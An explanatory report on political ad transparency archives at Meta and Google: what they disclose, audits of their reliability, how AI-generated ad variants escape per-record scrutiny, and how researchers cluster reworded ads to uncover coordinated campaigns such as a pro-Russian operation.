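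Meta also hides precise locations. It reports postal codes and larger areas as the advertiser entered them, but if an ad targets people within a mile of a particular hospital, Meta lists only the radius and an unnamed place in that city. For ads created before November 1, 2021, "false" in the custom audience column can mean that the advertiser used a list and later deleted it.

According to Meta's *Overview*, Meta updates the targeting data on the first of each month, covering the period up to the 21st of the month before. On that schedule, researchers would not have received the targeting data for an ad that ran in the last 12 days before the American midterm elections of November 3, 2026, until December 1, four weeks after the vote. Meta deletes the targeting data after seven years, so the oldest will disappear in August 2027.

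Meta's *Get access* also limits access to people at accredited, nonprofit academic institutions or nonprofit research institutions, so reporters at commercial news outlets do not qualify. Approved researchers work inside Meta's computing environment and may publish tables and graphs but no confidential or personal data. Meta paused new applications on December 19, 2025, and the notice was still on the page in August 2026.

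After Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU in October 2025, it removed the details of audience targeting and daily spending there, Sam Jeffers of the British transparency group Who Targets Me told Indicator, a publication on digital investigations. Meta now shows only one total for each advertiser since 2019. Google deleted its whole archive of EU political ads.

### Google's shorter list of options

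Like Meta's archive, Google's shows the ad, the payer, and ranges for spending and impressions, and it keeps political ads for seven years. Its spending ranges can be narrower than Meta's, such as $200 to $300 in an example from PPC Land's trade-press article *Google adds political ads to transparency center*. Narrower ranges help little when an advertiser runs a thousand versions of an ad and spends very little on each, because the lowest range still starts at zero.

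Google differs most on targeting. *How to get started with the Political Ads Transparency Report dataset* (Ayodele and Weiss, 2023), written by two Google employees, shows how anyone can search the public dataset for ads by the audience the advertiser chose. Its sample query returns 149 ads aimed at women in Florida in the six weeks before the 2022 midterms, along with each ad's advertiser and targeted gender and location. On Meta, only approved researchers could get this targeting information for individual ads.

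Google can readily publish this because election advertisers have few targeting choices to disclose. In November 2019 Google announced that it would limit election ad targeting to age, gender, location down to the postal code, and context, which means placing an ad next to content on a subject such as climate change (Axios' *Google changes to political ad policy to limit targeting* (2019)). As of August 2026, Google's policy still allows only these four kinds of targeting and rules out targeting a radius around a location. An election advertiser on Google therefore cannot upload a list of nurses or target people by an interest in nursing.

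The limits make microtargeting coarser, but a campaign could still write a different message for every postal code, or for men and women of each age group within it. The archive would then record the audience for each message, which Meta's public records do not.

The rules are looser for political ads that do not count as election ads, such as a fuel-tax ad that names no politician, party or ballot measure. Google's *Political content in personalized ads* bars advertisers from using their own customer lists or lookalike audiences to promote political opinions or campaigns, but they may still choose from Google's ready-made audiences, which group people by interests, life events and other traits. In the United States, ads like the fuel-tax one are left out of the political archive, so the public cannot see how much was spent on them or how they were targeted.

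Finding an ad is also harder on Google. Indicator's *A guide to investigating digital ad libraries* noted that Google's archive had no keyword search, which still appears to be true. Google's help page *Ads transparency* describes searches only by the name of an advertiser or website, with filters for details such as date and location. The bulk dataset may not be a substitute, because the rows in Ayodele and Weiss's example link to each ad instead of containing its text. A reporter who has heard about one of the fuel-tax ads can search Meta's archive for "diesel", including words in images and in the sound of videos, but needs some idea of who paid for the ad to find it on Google.

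Google's information about the payer is probably more reliable. Election advertisers must supply a name when Google verifies them, and must verify their identity again to change it. For most ad formats, Google writes the "paid for by" text itself from that information. Other advertisers can edit the payer name shown to the public.

### Testing the records

Edelson and colleagues collected nearly 3.7 million ads from Facebook's American archive between May 2018 and June 2019 and checked how reliable the records were. They could see only archived ads, so their results don't cover political ads that Facebook missed.

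In the archive, 68,879 pages (54.6 percent) never gave a funding statement for any of their political ads, and another 13.7 percent gave one for only some. Ads without a statement numbered 357,099 and cost at least $37 million. These were undeclared ads that Facebook caught after they started running, so the field for the sponsor's name was empty.

These figures look worse by page than by spending. The pages that never gave a statement were mostly small and accounted for 5.4 percent of the ads and 2.4 percent of the spending. For most pages that sometimes gave a statement, the researchers could fill the gaps from the page's other ads, as long as those ads all named the same payer. The missing statements matter little for tracing where most of the money came from, but they leave the field empty in many of the records needed to find a small sponsor that wanted to stay hidden.

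A completed sponsor field was not necessarily accurate. During the study, Facebook rejected a few entries, such as its own name and those of its executives, but otherwise accepted what advertisers typed. After the researchers raised the problem with the company, a Vice reporter bought ads that falsely named US Senate candidates as the payers. The ads ran, and their records were still in the archive, uncorrected, when the audit was published.

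Outsiders cannot check most statements against bank records, so the researchers tested whether the wording followed Facebook's rules. Three experts read a random sample of 330 statements and judged that 77 percent did. Another 20 percent contained extra material, such as an address, which was probably innocent. Two percent used an abbreviation that hid the payer's name, and 1 percent did not identify anyone, as in "the admins". The test could not detect a false name that looked plausible.

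Spelling caused a larger problem than vagueness. Some advertisers entered their names in several ways, with different punctuation or typing errors, and each spelling counted as a separate sponsor. These advertisers accounted for 300,000 ads and $61 million, nearly 10 percent of all spending. The researchers merged the variants with software that ignored spaces, punctuation and capital letters, and a manual check of 1,776 statements found only 15 mistaken merges. The method handles honest mistakes, but the researchers say it would not work against someone trying to avoid it. Variants still affect searches today because Meta's API matches only the complete funding statement. A search for "Maria" does not return ads paid for by "Maria C. Lee for America".

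Facebook had promised to keep political ads for seven years, but 7,817 ads that the researchers had downloaded were no longer available when they checked again. Facebook had removed 2,181 of them under a retroactive grace period for undeclared ads from May 2018, and 2,194 because it had decided to exempt news publishers. The other 3,442 probably disappeared because advertisers disputed the political label. One of the researchers read a random sample of 300 removed ads and found that 79 percent did not seem to belong in the archive, so many removals were reasonable. The rest included ads from candidates' own campaigns, which Facebook's rules cover without exception.

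Other ads were missing because of software errors. Facebook's summary listed 16,160 ads that the researchers could not retrieve, and the company confirmed that a bug affected ads from certain deleted pages. It restored 46,210 ads, worth at least $7.4 million, after the researchers asked about missing material. Later, an outage made 40 percent of the archive inaccessible. Facebook did not announce it, and outside researchers discovered it. In most months the missing ads were a small part of the archive, but the researchers could not have known that ads had disappeared without keeping their own copies.

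Meta has since fixed some of these problems. By the time the audit appeared, Facebook had begun to vet funding statements and introduced stricter checks on the people who run large pages. A vetted name can still belong to a front group, but if the group is legally registered, investigators can look up who is behind it. The API's documentation still describes the funding statement as information the purchaser provides. In 2019 the API gave researchers no access to images or videos. Its keyword search now covers both, but users still cannot download archived ads in bulk.

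Meta now releases a monthly list of ads that have lost their political label, but the list is part of the targeting dataset, so only approved researchers can use it.

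## How one message becomes thousands of versions, and what the archive keeps of them

An archive creates one record per ad, but people may see a single ad in many versions. How much of this variety the archive keeps depends on how the campaign and the platform produce the versions. On Meta, they can do this in three ways.

| How the versions arise | What becomes a record | What shares one record | What the archive does not store |
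|---|---|---|---|
| The campaign uploads each version as its own ad | Every version | Nothing | Nothing of the wording |
| The campaign uploads several texts, headlines and images for one ad, and Meta combines them | The ad | All the parts, with one spending range and one audience | Which combinations ran, and who saw each |
| Meta's software alters the ad as it shows it | The ad | All the altered forms | The altered text or image that each person saw |

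### A separate ad for every version

Until 2017, advertisers who wanted several versions of a message on Facebook had to create a separate ad for each one. Each ad had one image or video, one main text, one headline and one description, according to *The Evolution of Meta Ads Copy and Creative Control*, a history by the advertising trainer Jon Loomer. Facebook's 2018 archive suits this arrangement because it keeps one record for each wording.

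Campaigns can still upload each version as a separate ad. If Fair Roads Ohio, the invented sponsor from the previous section, does this with 1,000 fuel-tax texts, the archive holds 1,000 records, each pairing one text with a breakdown of the people who saw it. A reporter who finds the records can compare what the sponsor told farmers with what it told nurses. But spending on each version may fall into the archive's lowest range.

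The campaign can also choose a different audience for each text. Meta does not let advertisers select a gender or a postal code for housing, employment or financial ads, but its developer guide, *Special Ad Categories*, notes that the label for political ads does not affect audience options.

Uploading 1,000 ads takes little work, because Meta lets advertisers' own software create them, but timing matters more. In February, Meta (2026) announced that it would block new political ads in the last week of the midterm campaign but let ads with at least one earlier impression continue. A campaign that wanted 1,000 versions available that week had to run each of them beforehand, so the archive may include ads that were launched as a reserve and barely used. Meta counted more than 18 million American entries in its archive at the time of the announcement, but that figure is not a count of distinct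 messages.

### One ad, many combinations

In 2017 Meta introduced Dynamic Creative, which accepts up to 30 parts for a single ad: ten images or videos and five each of main texts, headlines, descriptions and buttons. Meta's system combines them and looks for the combinations that perform best. A full set allows 10 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 6,250 versions. In 2019 Meta also began letting advertisers supply several texts and headlines for many ordinary ads.

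Jon Loomer's *You Are Generating Countless Ad Variations* starts with a more typical ad, which has one image, five texts and five headlines. That gives 1 × 5 × 5 = 25 combinations. If the advertiser also accepts five texts and five headlines that Meta's AI suggests, there are 1 × 10 × 10 = 100. Using a video in place of the image in some positions, such as Instagram's short-video feed, doubles that to 200. (Loomer gives 400, which does not follow from his own inputs.)

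Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API* gives an example in which an advertiser writes one clumsy sentence about cheap televisions and Meta's model adds four that are more polished. The model draws on the advertiser's text, earlier ads and page. All five texts belong to the same ad. The advertiser can read them before the ad starts, and if any of them is unacceptable, Meta tells the advertiser to create a new ad without the feature.

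The archive lists an ad's texts and headlines together in one record. It gives one spending range, one impressions range and one breakdown of viewers by age, gender and region for the whole ad. The record doesn't show spending or audience for each combination, or whether a particular combination ever ran. Because Meta's system favors the parts that perform well, one listed text may have received nearly all the impressions and another none.

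Fact-checking is harder when a claim depends on which headline appears with an ad's text. Suppose a fuel-tax ad has the text "Senator Hale voted for it twice" and two possible headlines, "The new fuel tax" and "The plan to close rural clinics." If Hale voted twice for the tax but against the closures, the ad is accurate with the first headline and false with the second. A fact-checker who finds the archive record sees the text and both headlines but cannot tell whether anyone saw the false pairing.

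Combining parts also lets different groups see different messages without the advertiser targeting them. Suppose Fair Roads Ohio puts its text for nurses and its text about diesel prices into one ad and aims it at every adult in Ohio. Meta's system learns that women respond more to the first text and men to the second. Each text gets 500 impressions, and women make up 90 percent of the audience for the nurses' text and 10 percent for the diesel text. The public record shows an audience that is 50 percent women, the same as if women and men had seen each text equally. The targeting dataset for approved researchers doesn't reveal the difference either, because the advertiser's only choice was "adults in Ohio".

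The number of records also becomes a worse measure of activity. In 2016 each combination needed its own ad, so 5.9 million different combinations from the Trump campaign would have produced 5.9 million records if the archive had existed. Today the same number would fit into 944 ads with 6,250 combinations each. A researcher who counted only records could conclude that a campaign had cut back on testing when it had moved the testing inside its ads.

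Shared records have one advantage, a better estimate of total spending. If Fair Roads Ohio uploads 1,000 texts separately and spends $40 on each, the archive's spending ranges set almost no lower limit on its total. If it puts five texts in each ad, it has 200 ads at $200 each, all in the $100–499 range, so its total must be at least $20,000.

Meta's systems can hold much more detail about each text. *Ad Account Ad Creatives*, Meta's technical reference for advertisers' software, lists separate fields for every text in an ad, including its language, a target audience, the original text that a model worked from, and a code for where the text came from. The codes distinguish suggestions that the advertiser used unedited from those it edited, and mark machine translations. The reference does not explain how Meta fills in the audience field or how often advertisers use it. If an ad's texts come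 from Meta's tools, Meta can record which original each one came from, but the public record has no place for this information.

### Changes made while the ad runs

Meta's *Advantage+ Creative* describes software that automatically creates variations of an ad and shows each account a personalized one, "based on what they're most likely to respond to". An advertiser who submits one text and one image may therefore reach people with many versions. The delivered version, meaning the exact text and image one person saw, can differ from anything the advertiser uploaded.

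Meta's *Get Started with Advantage+ Creative* lists the individual features. Several of them can change what an ad tells the viewer:

- Meta can use a text in a different position, for instance as a headline, add an introduction taken from the headlines, and highlight key sentences.
- It can translate the text.
- It can lay the advertiser's text over the image, expand the image beyond its original edges or, for product ads, generate new backgrounds.
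- It can display another user's comment below the ad.
- It can reveal information from the advertiser's website when someone looks at the ad for a few seconds.

If Meta applied the comment feature to political ads, it could show a Fair Roads Ohio ad that mentions only the price of diesel above a comment in which a stranger accuses the governor of taking bribes. The sponsor would have neither written that accusation nor paid anyone to write it. The fields that Meta documents for an archive record cover the ad's own texts, with no place for a comment chosen for one viewer.

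Most of these changes rearrange or decorate existing material. Meta's model does write new texts, but it does so before the ad starts, so the advertiser can review them. Meta's documentation does not describe a system that writes a new political message for each viewer when the ad is shown. Some origin codes in its technical reference refer to generating text for a "user cohort", which suggests that the company has at least worked on texts for particular groups of users.

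If a platform wrote a new text for every impression, storing them all would not be difficult. A million texts of 200 characters each take up about 200 megabytes, which fits on a phone. Privacy would be a harder problem, because publishing a text written for one person could reveal what the platform knows about her, such as her night shifts or an illness in the family. An archive could publish a sample with personal details removed, or give the full set only to approved researchers. Either way, the public would see less than it does of an ordinary ad.

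Sponsors may not know exactly what people saw either. Meta's guide lists eight features whose results advertisers can preview, and the list doesn't include translation or user comments. When advertisers create ads through software, they have to switch on most features, but the one that fits images to different positions is on by default. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) reports complaints from agencies that Advantage+ added links, translations and AI images to ads without their consent. One agency, Exverus, pulled ads that were already running. Meta's new terms make advertisers solely responsible for such changes from October 30, 2026, four days before the midterm elections.

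This weakens the link between a sponsor and the words in its archived ads. The funding statement identifies who paid, and readers naturally assume the payer approved the message. If a translation turns "may raise prices" into "will raise prices", the sponsor is responsible under Meta's terms, even if nobody on its staff read the sentence.

### Generative tools and political advertisers

Meta barred political advertisers from its generative AI ad tools soon after it introduced them. BusinessLIVE's *Meta bars political advertisers from using generative AI ad tools* (2023) reported in November that the rule also covered ads for housing, employment, credit and health, among others. Legislators had warned that such tools could speed the spread of election misinformation. Marketing Brew's *Meta restricts some AI use in political ads ahead of 2024 election* (2023) noted that campaigns could still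 use other companies' tools. Political advertisers remained barred when Meta later offered its text and image tools to more businesses, according to EMARKETER's *Meta is expanding access to AI-generated creative tools*.

It is less clear whether the bar still applies. Neither Meta's February 2026 plan for the midterms nor its political ad policy as of November 2026 mentions it. The policy requires advertisers to disclose certain realistic images, video and audio. It used to cover media "digitally created or altered" by any means, but Meta has narrowed it to media from "third-party generative AI tools". The new wording would make sense if the bar still applied, since political advertisers would then have only other companies' AI tools to disclose. It would make equal sense if Meta had lifted the bar, because Meta labels some images from its own tools and may see no need for advertisers to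 disclose them.

The disclosure rule does not cover written text. Fair Roads Ohio could run 1,000 texts written by a language model with an ordinary photograph of a gas pump without disclosing anything. When a political ad contains digitally created media, the advertiser flags the whole set of parts, so if one image out of ten came from an AI tool, the flag alone does not show which one.

Barring campaigns from Meta's tools would help the archive a little, perhaps by accident, because campaigns would have to write their texts elsewhere and upload them, and uploaded texts appear in records. However, the ban might not stop every automatic change, because Meta describes the new backgrounds, overlays, expanded images and stickers as AI-generated but does not describe moving texts between positions that way. The ban could also affect only ads that Meta knows are political, and the audits found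 that Meta misses most political ads that advertisers do not declare.

*Meta to bar political advertisers from using generative AI ads tools* reported that Google instead planned in 2023 to block a list of "political keywords" from prompts to its image tools. Google also planned to require disclosure of synthetic content that realistically depicts people or events in election ads. The keyword filter would apply to the prompt, whoever the advertiser was. It would block a prompt that names a candidate, but a request for a picture of a tired nurse at a gas pump might contain no word on the list.

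### Whether tailored versions persuade more

Even if messages cost little to write, a campaign has no reason to produce 1,000 versions when one good version works just as well. In *Generative AI in Political Advertising*, LaChapelle and Tucker (2023) set out the case for producing many. A model can refine messages for voter groups and their subgroups hundreds or thousands of times a day, and small campaigns can do this without the large digital teams that only rich campaigns could afford.

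The most direct early test of whether personalizing AI-written political messages makes them more persuasive is Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They built an application that passed participants' personal details to GPT-4, which wrote each person a political message in real time. In a randomized experiment with 8,587 people, the tailored messages raised support for the stance they argued for by 4.83 percentage points on average. Messages that GPT-4 wrote without personal details raised it by 6.20 points. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.226).

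A small study can miss a real effect, but these figures put a rough limit on its size. A gap of 1.37 points with that p-value implies a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3.6 points in favor of the general message to about 0.8 points in favor of the tailored one. Tailoring may have helped slightly, but a large benefit is unlikely for this model and these issues.

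Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) reported more positive results for tailoring in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. Participants rated political ads as more persuasive when the ads matched their personalities. The study also showed that a language model could produce such ads automatically. But these ratings are weaker evidence than a change in the reader's own opinion, which Hackenburg and Margetts measured.

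The larger experiments of 2025 mostly involved conversations with chatbots, which can respond to what a person says. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51 percent, and changing its instructions by as much as 27 percent. Personalization added less than one percentage point, in line with the limit implied by the 2024 experiment. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect from personalization in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a study of 900 people in short debates. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, gender, politics and similar details, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 percent of the debates where one was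 more persuasive than the other. Without those details it was not clearly better than a human. This result is harder to apply to ads because the study compared GPT-4 with human debaters, while a campaign's alternative to a personalized ad is a good general message from the same model.

Models have improved since these experiments, but a better model can also write a better general message. Tailoring benefits a sponsor only by the number of extra people it persuades compared with the general message. If it adds half a percentage point, it would win over 500 more people among 100,000 who read the message carefully. That is worth having when the writing costs almost nothing, but people scrolling through a feed do not read as carefully as participants in an experiment.

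Evidence on real political ads suggests that their effects are also small before any tailoring. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, review an analysis of 40 field experiments that found no average effect of campaign contact and advertising on candidate choice in American general elections. An eight-month social media campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters produced small differences in turnout. Another experiment removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on how favorably people viewed the candidates. If an ad changes few votes, tailoring it can add only a fraction of that small effect.

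LaChapelle and Tucker point out that most digital campaigning aims to raise money and bring out supporters. The experiments on tailored opinion messages do not measure donations or turnout. A fundraising team can count how much each version raises, so it has a reason to try many versions and can quickly find out which ones work.

Testing 1,000 versions properly is expensive, however. If one version gets clicks from 1.0 percent of impressions and another from 1.1 percent, a campaign needs about 163,000 impressions of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. For 1,000 versions that is 163 million impressions, or about $1.6 million at an assumed price of $10 per thousand. Campaigns can save money by dropping weak versions early, and platforms can predict how a new version will do from similar ads, but a small campaign can still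 afford to write far more versions than it can meaningfully compare.

Campaigns also lose some control over the message. When LaChapelle and Tucker asked ChatGPT for an ad for a fictional candidate, the result included promises of local jobs and cheaper prescription drugs that they hadn't requested. Other prompts produced made-up web addresses. They also warned that a model writing for many groups may take different positions for each, so the campaign may not know everything it has promised. Current models follow instructions much better than the 2023 tools did, but someone still has to check the results, and reading 1,000 versions at two minutes each takes more than 33 hours.

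The Honest Ads Act's sponsors worried that candidates would deliberately contradict themselves to different audiences. A candidate who uses a model to write ads could contradict themselves by accident. If each version is a separate ad, opponents and reporters have a good chance of noticing the contradiction in the archive, so a cautious campaign has a reason to run fewer versions.

### Versions in the 2026 midterms

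There is good evidence that campaigns used AI to make ads in 2026, but very little about how many versions they made. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reported in late October that more than 200 AI-made commercials had been identified, but each could have run in one version or in hundreds. Campaigns spent $137 million on AI-made ads, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), but that doesn't show how many versions they made either, since a sponsor can spend a million dollars on a single video.

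*The AI Election Ad Surge* (2026), an opinion article in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, comes closest to addressing this point. It says that campaigns are "producing more versions, for more screens, at unprecedented speed" and that AI can turn one approved ad into hundreds of variations for different audiences. It gives no count of versions and names no campaign that did this. It also argues for the advertising industry's own transparency program, which would matter more if its claim about the number of versions were true.

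Meta's archive could provide part of the missing evidence. Its records list each ad's texts and headlines, so researchers could compare the average number per political ad in October 2022 and October 2026, and count the distinct texts that each sponsor ran. A sharp rise would support the claim about versions, but it would not show whether people or models wrote the texts. The count would also omit every change that Meta's software made as it showed the ads.

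## Grouping versions and linking them to one sponsor

An archive stores ads one at a time, so researchers who want to study different versions of an ad have to group them themselves. They usually start by using software to group texts with nearly identical wording, a technique called near-duplicate clustering. This works well on copied and lightly edited ads but fails when a language model has reworded them. Software that compares meaning instead of words can match many reworded ads, but it also groups ads from unrelated sponsors. Even grouping the versions correctly doesn't identify their sponsor, so researchers also look for shared web addresses, images and other traces.

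### Measuring the overlap between two texts

The software splits each text into overlapping sequences of words, called shingles. "Vote no on the fuel tax" contains four sequences of three words: "vote no on", "no on the", "on the fuel" and "the fuel tax". Sequences preserve some of the word order, so two ads don't count as similar just because both contain "vote", "the" and "tax".

The Jaccard index measures the overlap. It divides the number of sequences that texts A and B share by the number of different sequences that appear in either of them:

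J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index runs from 0, when the texts have no sequence in common, to 1, when they have all the same ones. Three ads from Fair Roads Ohio, the invented sponsor from earlier sections, show how it behaves:

- Original: "After a twelve-hour night, the drive home shouldn't cost more. Vote no on the fuel tax."
- Light edit: "After a twelve-hour shift, the drive home shouldn't cost more. Vote no on the fuel tax."
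- A language model's rewording: "Nurses work until dawn. Don't let Ohio charge them extra to get back to their families: reject the new gas levy."

The original has 14 sequences. Replacing "night" with "shift" breaks the three that contain "night", so the light edit shares 11 sequences with the original. The two texts have 17 distinct sequences in total, so the index is 11/17, or 0.65. One new word out of sixteen lowers the score this much because the ad is so short. Changing the last word instead would break only one sequence, and the index would be 13/15, or 0.87.

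The rewording shares no word sequence with the original, so it scores 0. Comparing single words hardly helps, because the two texts share only the word "the".

An unrelated group's ad can easily score higher than the sponsor's own rewording. If a truckers' association runs the ad "Truckers already pay enough. Vote no on the fuel tax," that ad and the original share four of the 18 sequences found in either text, for an index of 0.22.

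### Finding similar pairs among trillions

The calculation is simple for two ads, but repeating it for every pair in an archive is slow. Edelson and colleagues worked with 3,685,558 ads, which make about 6.8 trillion pairs. Leskovec (2024) estimates in slides for a Stanford course that comparing every pair among one million documents takes five days at a million comparisons per second. At that speed, 6.8 trillion pairs would take more than two months.

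*Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter, explains a shortcut using the example of finding copied or mirrored web pages. The shortcut relies on MinHash, a method that turns each text into a short list of numbers. It can be pictured as putting every word sequence in the archive into a random order and recording which of each ad's sequences comes first. The original and the light edit have 17 sequences between them, each equally likely to come first. The two ads record the same result if that sequence is one of the 11 they share, and different results if it is one of the other six. The chance of a match is therefore 11/17, which is exactly their Jaccard index.

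The software repeats this with, say, 100 random orders and keeps the 100 results as the ad's signature. The share of positions where two signatures agree estimates the Jaccard index, with a typical error of about 0.05 for these two ads. In practice, the software replaces each shuffle with a formula called a hash function, which gives every sequence a scrambled number, and keeps the lowest number.

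For a short ad, a signature may take up more space than the text. Signatures are mainly useful for finding likely matches without comparing every pair of ads. The software divides each signature into bands, for instance 20 bands of five numbers, and puts ads with identical numbers in a band into the same bucket. It then compares two ads in full only if they share at least one bucket.

If two ads have a Jaccard index of s, each number in their signatures matches with probability s. All r numbers in a band match with probability s^r, so the band fails to match with probability 1 − s^r. All b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance that the software compares the two ads is therefore:

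P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 20 bands of five rows, the formula gives these results:

| Jaccard index of the pair | Example | Chance of a full comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model's rewording | 0 |
| 0.2 | | 0.006 |
| 0.22 | The truckers' ad | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | | 0.47 |
| 0.65 | The light edit | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | | 0.9996 |

The steep rise between 0.2 and 0.8 makes the method useful because the software skips nearly all the dissimilar pairs and almost none of the very similar ones. Researchers can move the rise by changing the bands. In a teaching example from Castillo's *Locality-Sensitive Hashing (LSH)*, using 15 bands of five rows reduces false matches but misses more real ones. With those bands, the chance of comparing the light edit with the original would fall from 0.91 to 0.84.

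Clustering software often puts two ads in the same group if a chain of matches connects them, so an edit that doesn't match the original can still join the group through another edit. A thousand lightly edited versions provide many such chains, but a thousand thorough rewordings provide none, whatever bands are chosen, because the formula gives zero whenever s is zero.

### Pages that ran the same ads

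Edelson and colleagues also grouped ads by similar text. They searched the first year of Facebook's American archive for clusters of pages that had run highly similar ads without declaring that they were working together. They then checked each cluster's page names, websites, ad texts and links by hand. They reported 172 clusters, although the types they list add up to 186.

| Type of cluster | Clusters | Total spending |
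|---|---|---|
| Political campaigns | 70 | $19.4 million |
| Nonprofit organizations | 35 | $8.3 million |
| Dubious commercial offers | 23 | $13.6 million |
| Corporate front groups | 19 | $371,000 |
| Ordinary businesses | 18 | $6.2 million |
| Inauthentic communities | 16 | $3.8 million |
| Clickbait | 5 | $59,863 |

About two thirds of the clusters were campaigns, nonprofits and businesses, and most of these seemed to have an innocent explanation. For example, 46 state pages of AARP, an organization for older Americans, ran nearly identical ads, each naming the local page as the payer. Several politicians ran the same ads, perhaps because they had hired the same consultant. A film's page and its production company's page both promoted the film. Copied wording is good evidence that pages are connected, but it doesn't show that anyone is hiding the connection.

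The clickbait clusters spent little but used many pages. BoredPanda, a Lithuanian entertainment company, had ads on 116 pages with names such as "Drunk Texts" and "Homestead & Survival". None of these pages ever named a payer, even after Facebook repeatedly took down their ads and put them in the political archive.

The 16 inauthentic communities looked like groups for people of a particular place, race or class. At certain times all the pages in a cluster promoted the same content, while their funding statements named different organizations that did not appear to exist. There were clusters on both the left and the right. One was the group of 23 low-spending pages described earlier, which included "Gathering Together" for Black women as well as the pages for Ohioans and union members. These pages usually started with apolitical posts that suited their audience and later added liberal political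 content, often on several pages at once. Their ads made 3.14 impressions per hundred people in Iowa and 2.5 in Ohio, compared with 0.5 nationwide.

The copied ads revealed this group. Each page had its own name, audience and stated payer, so without the matching text the archive would have shown 23 small, separate advertisers. Pages for Ohioans, Black women and union members are obvious places to tailor the wording. If a language model had written separate ads for each, a search for similar text would probably have missed the connection. The researchers acknowledged that their methods would not work against advertisers who tried to evade them.

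### Comparing texts by meaning

Reworded ads still have a similar meaning, which software can measure with embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a language model produces for a text. Developers train the model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is treated as an arrow, texts with similar meanings point in similar directions, even when they use different words.

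Richard, Giordani and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking information manipulation*, combined embeddings with a comparison of spelling. They work at Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online. They measure the distance in meaning as the angle between two embeddings divided by 180 degrees, so 0 means the same direction and 0.5 a right angle. Their software sorts each pair of texts as follows:

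1. If changing at most about 31 percent of the letters turns one text into the other, the pair is a copy.
2. If more letters differ but the distance in meaning is below 0.33, the pair is a rewording when both texts are in the same language and a translation when they are not.
3. Any other pair is unrelated.

The spelling test works better on short ads than comparing word sequences does. Changing "night" to "shift" alters four of the 67 letters in the Fair Roads ad, or 6 percent, so the lightly edited version easily counts as a copy. But the test is slow: comparing 1,000 messages with one another, about 500,000 pairs, took nearly three minutes on one processor core. At that rate, comparing all the pairs in the archive that Edelson and colleagues studied would take about 69 years, so an archive of that size needs many processors or a way to pick out likely pairs first.

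To test the method, Richard and colleagues took 300 short texts, including tweets about disasters, French book reviews and news headlines. They used ChatGPT to edit and reword the texts and DeepL to translate them into other languages. They then compared 9,000 of these altered pairs with 3,000 pairs of texts picked at random. The best embedding model separated the two sets with 99.2 percent precision and recall. The method judges only whether two texts mean the same thing, so it doesn't need to detect whether a machine wrote them.

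This result shows that embeddings can recognize a model's rewording. It is much weaker evidence that they can tell one sponsor's ads from another's, because two random headlines are usually about different subjects. The Fair Roads ad and the truckers' ad are harder to separate because both tell Ohioans to vote against the fuel tax, though they come from different sponsors. A threshold loose enough to include the nurses' rewording may well include the truckers' ad too.

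Suppose Fair Roads runs 1,000 versions while other groups run 3,000 ads with the same argument. Even a perfect grouping by meaning would put all 4,000 together, though only a quarter belong to Fair Roads. Chains of matches make this worse, since one mistaken link can merge two whole families. Even if only one unrelated pair in a thousand passed the test, 6.8 trillion pairs would produce 6.8 billion false links.

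Richard and colleagues therefore used a stricter threshold of 0.2 on real data, tweets that Twitter had released after removing accounts that spread Venezuelan government messages. After cleaning, the set contained 21,071 tweets from 239 accounts. The software found 9,381 copied pairs, 1,047 rewordings and 7,887 translations, and it separated the accounts into the same two groups that earlier researchers had found by other means. One group promoted varied subjects, including Mexican politicians and a television series, and the other only defended a businessman linked to the Venezuelan government. Because Twitter had already decided that these accounts were manipulating the platform, the test doesn't show how often the method would connect honest campaigns that happen to agree.

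### A pro-Russian campaign in the EU repository

Bouchaud and colleagues, at the research group AI Forensics, applied Viginum's method to ads in their audit of Meta's EU repository, described earlier. They first used a model to pick out undeclared political ads. They then linked pairs of ads that were copies, rewordings or translations of each other and treated each connected set as a possible campaign.

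This uncovered two large operations. One was a network of financial scam ads with a combined reach of at least 128 million accounts in ten countries in January and February 2024. The other was a set of 3,826 pro-Russian ads aimed at France and Germany, with a combined reach of more than 38 million accounts from August 2023 to March 2024. Both totals add up the reach of separate ads, so they count some people more than once.

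Within two days of the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, the pro-Russian campaign was running ads that accused Ukraine's president of diverting weapons that were then used against Israelis. In January 2024 it ran ads telling protesting French farmers that Ukrainian membership of the EU would ruin them. Meta had labeled fewer than 20 percent of the campaign's ads as political.

The ads had much in common with Doppelgänger, an operation known since 2022 for copying the websites of real newspapers. Earlier investigators had found it by searching the archive by hand, studying web addresses and noticing patterns in page names. Bouchaud and colleagues estimated that the operation was five to ten times larger than the earlier reports had suggested.

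Although the method could recognize rewordings, the campaign also copied its ads many times:

| Part of the campaign | Ads | Unique texts | Ads per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, aid to Ukraine, November 2023 | 463 | 72 | 6.4 |
| France, ads mentioning Israel | 222 | 47 | 4.7 |
| Germany, ads mentioning Israel | 149 | 36 | 4.1 |

A search for exact copies could have reduced the 463 German ads to 72 texts, but it could not have linked those texts to one another. Comparing their meaning helps with that. The report doesn't give separate counts for links that came from copies and links that came from rewordings, so it doesn't show how well the search would have worked if every ad had been different. Linking the ads would then have depended entirely on comparing meaning, in an archive that also holds ads from honest critics of aid to Ukraine.

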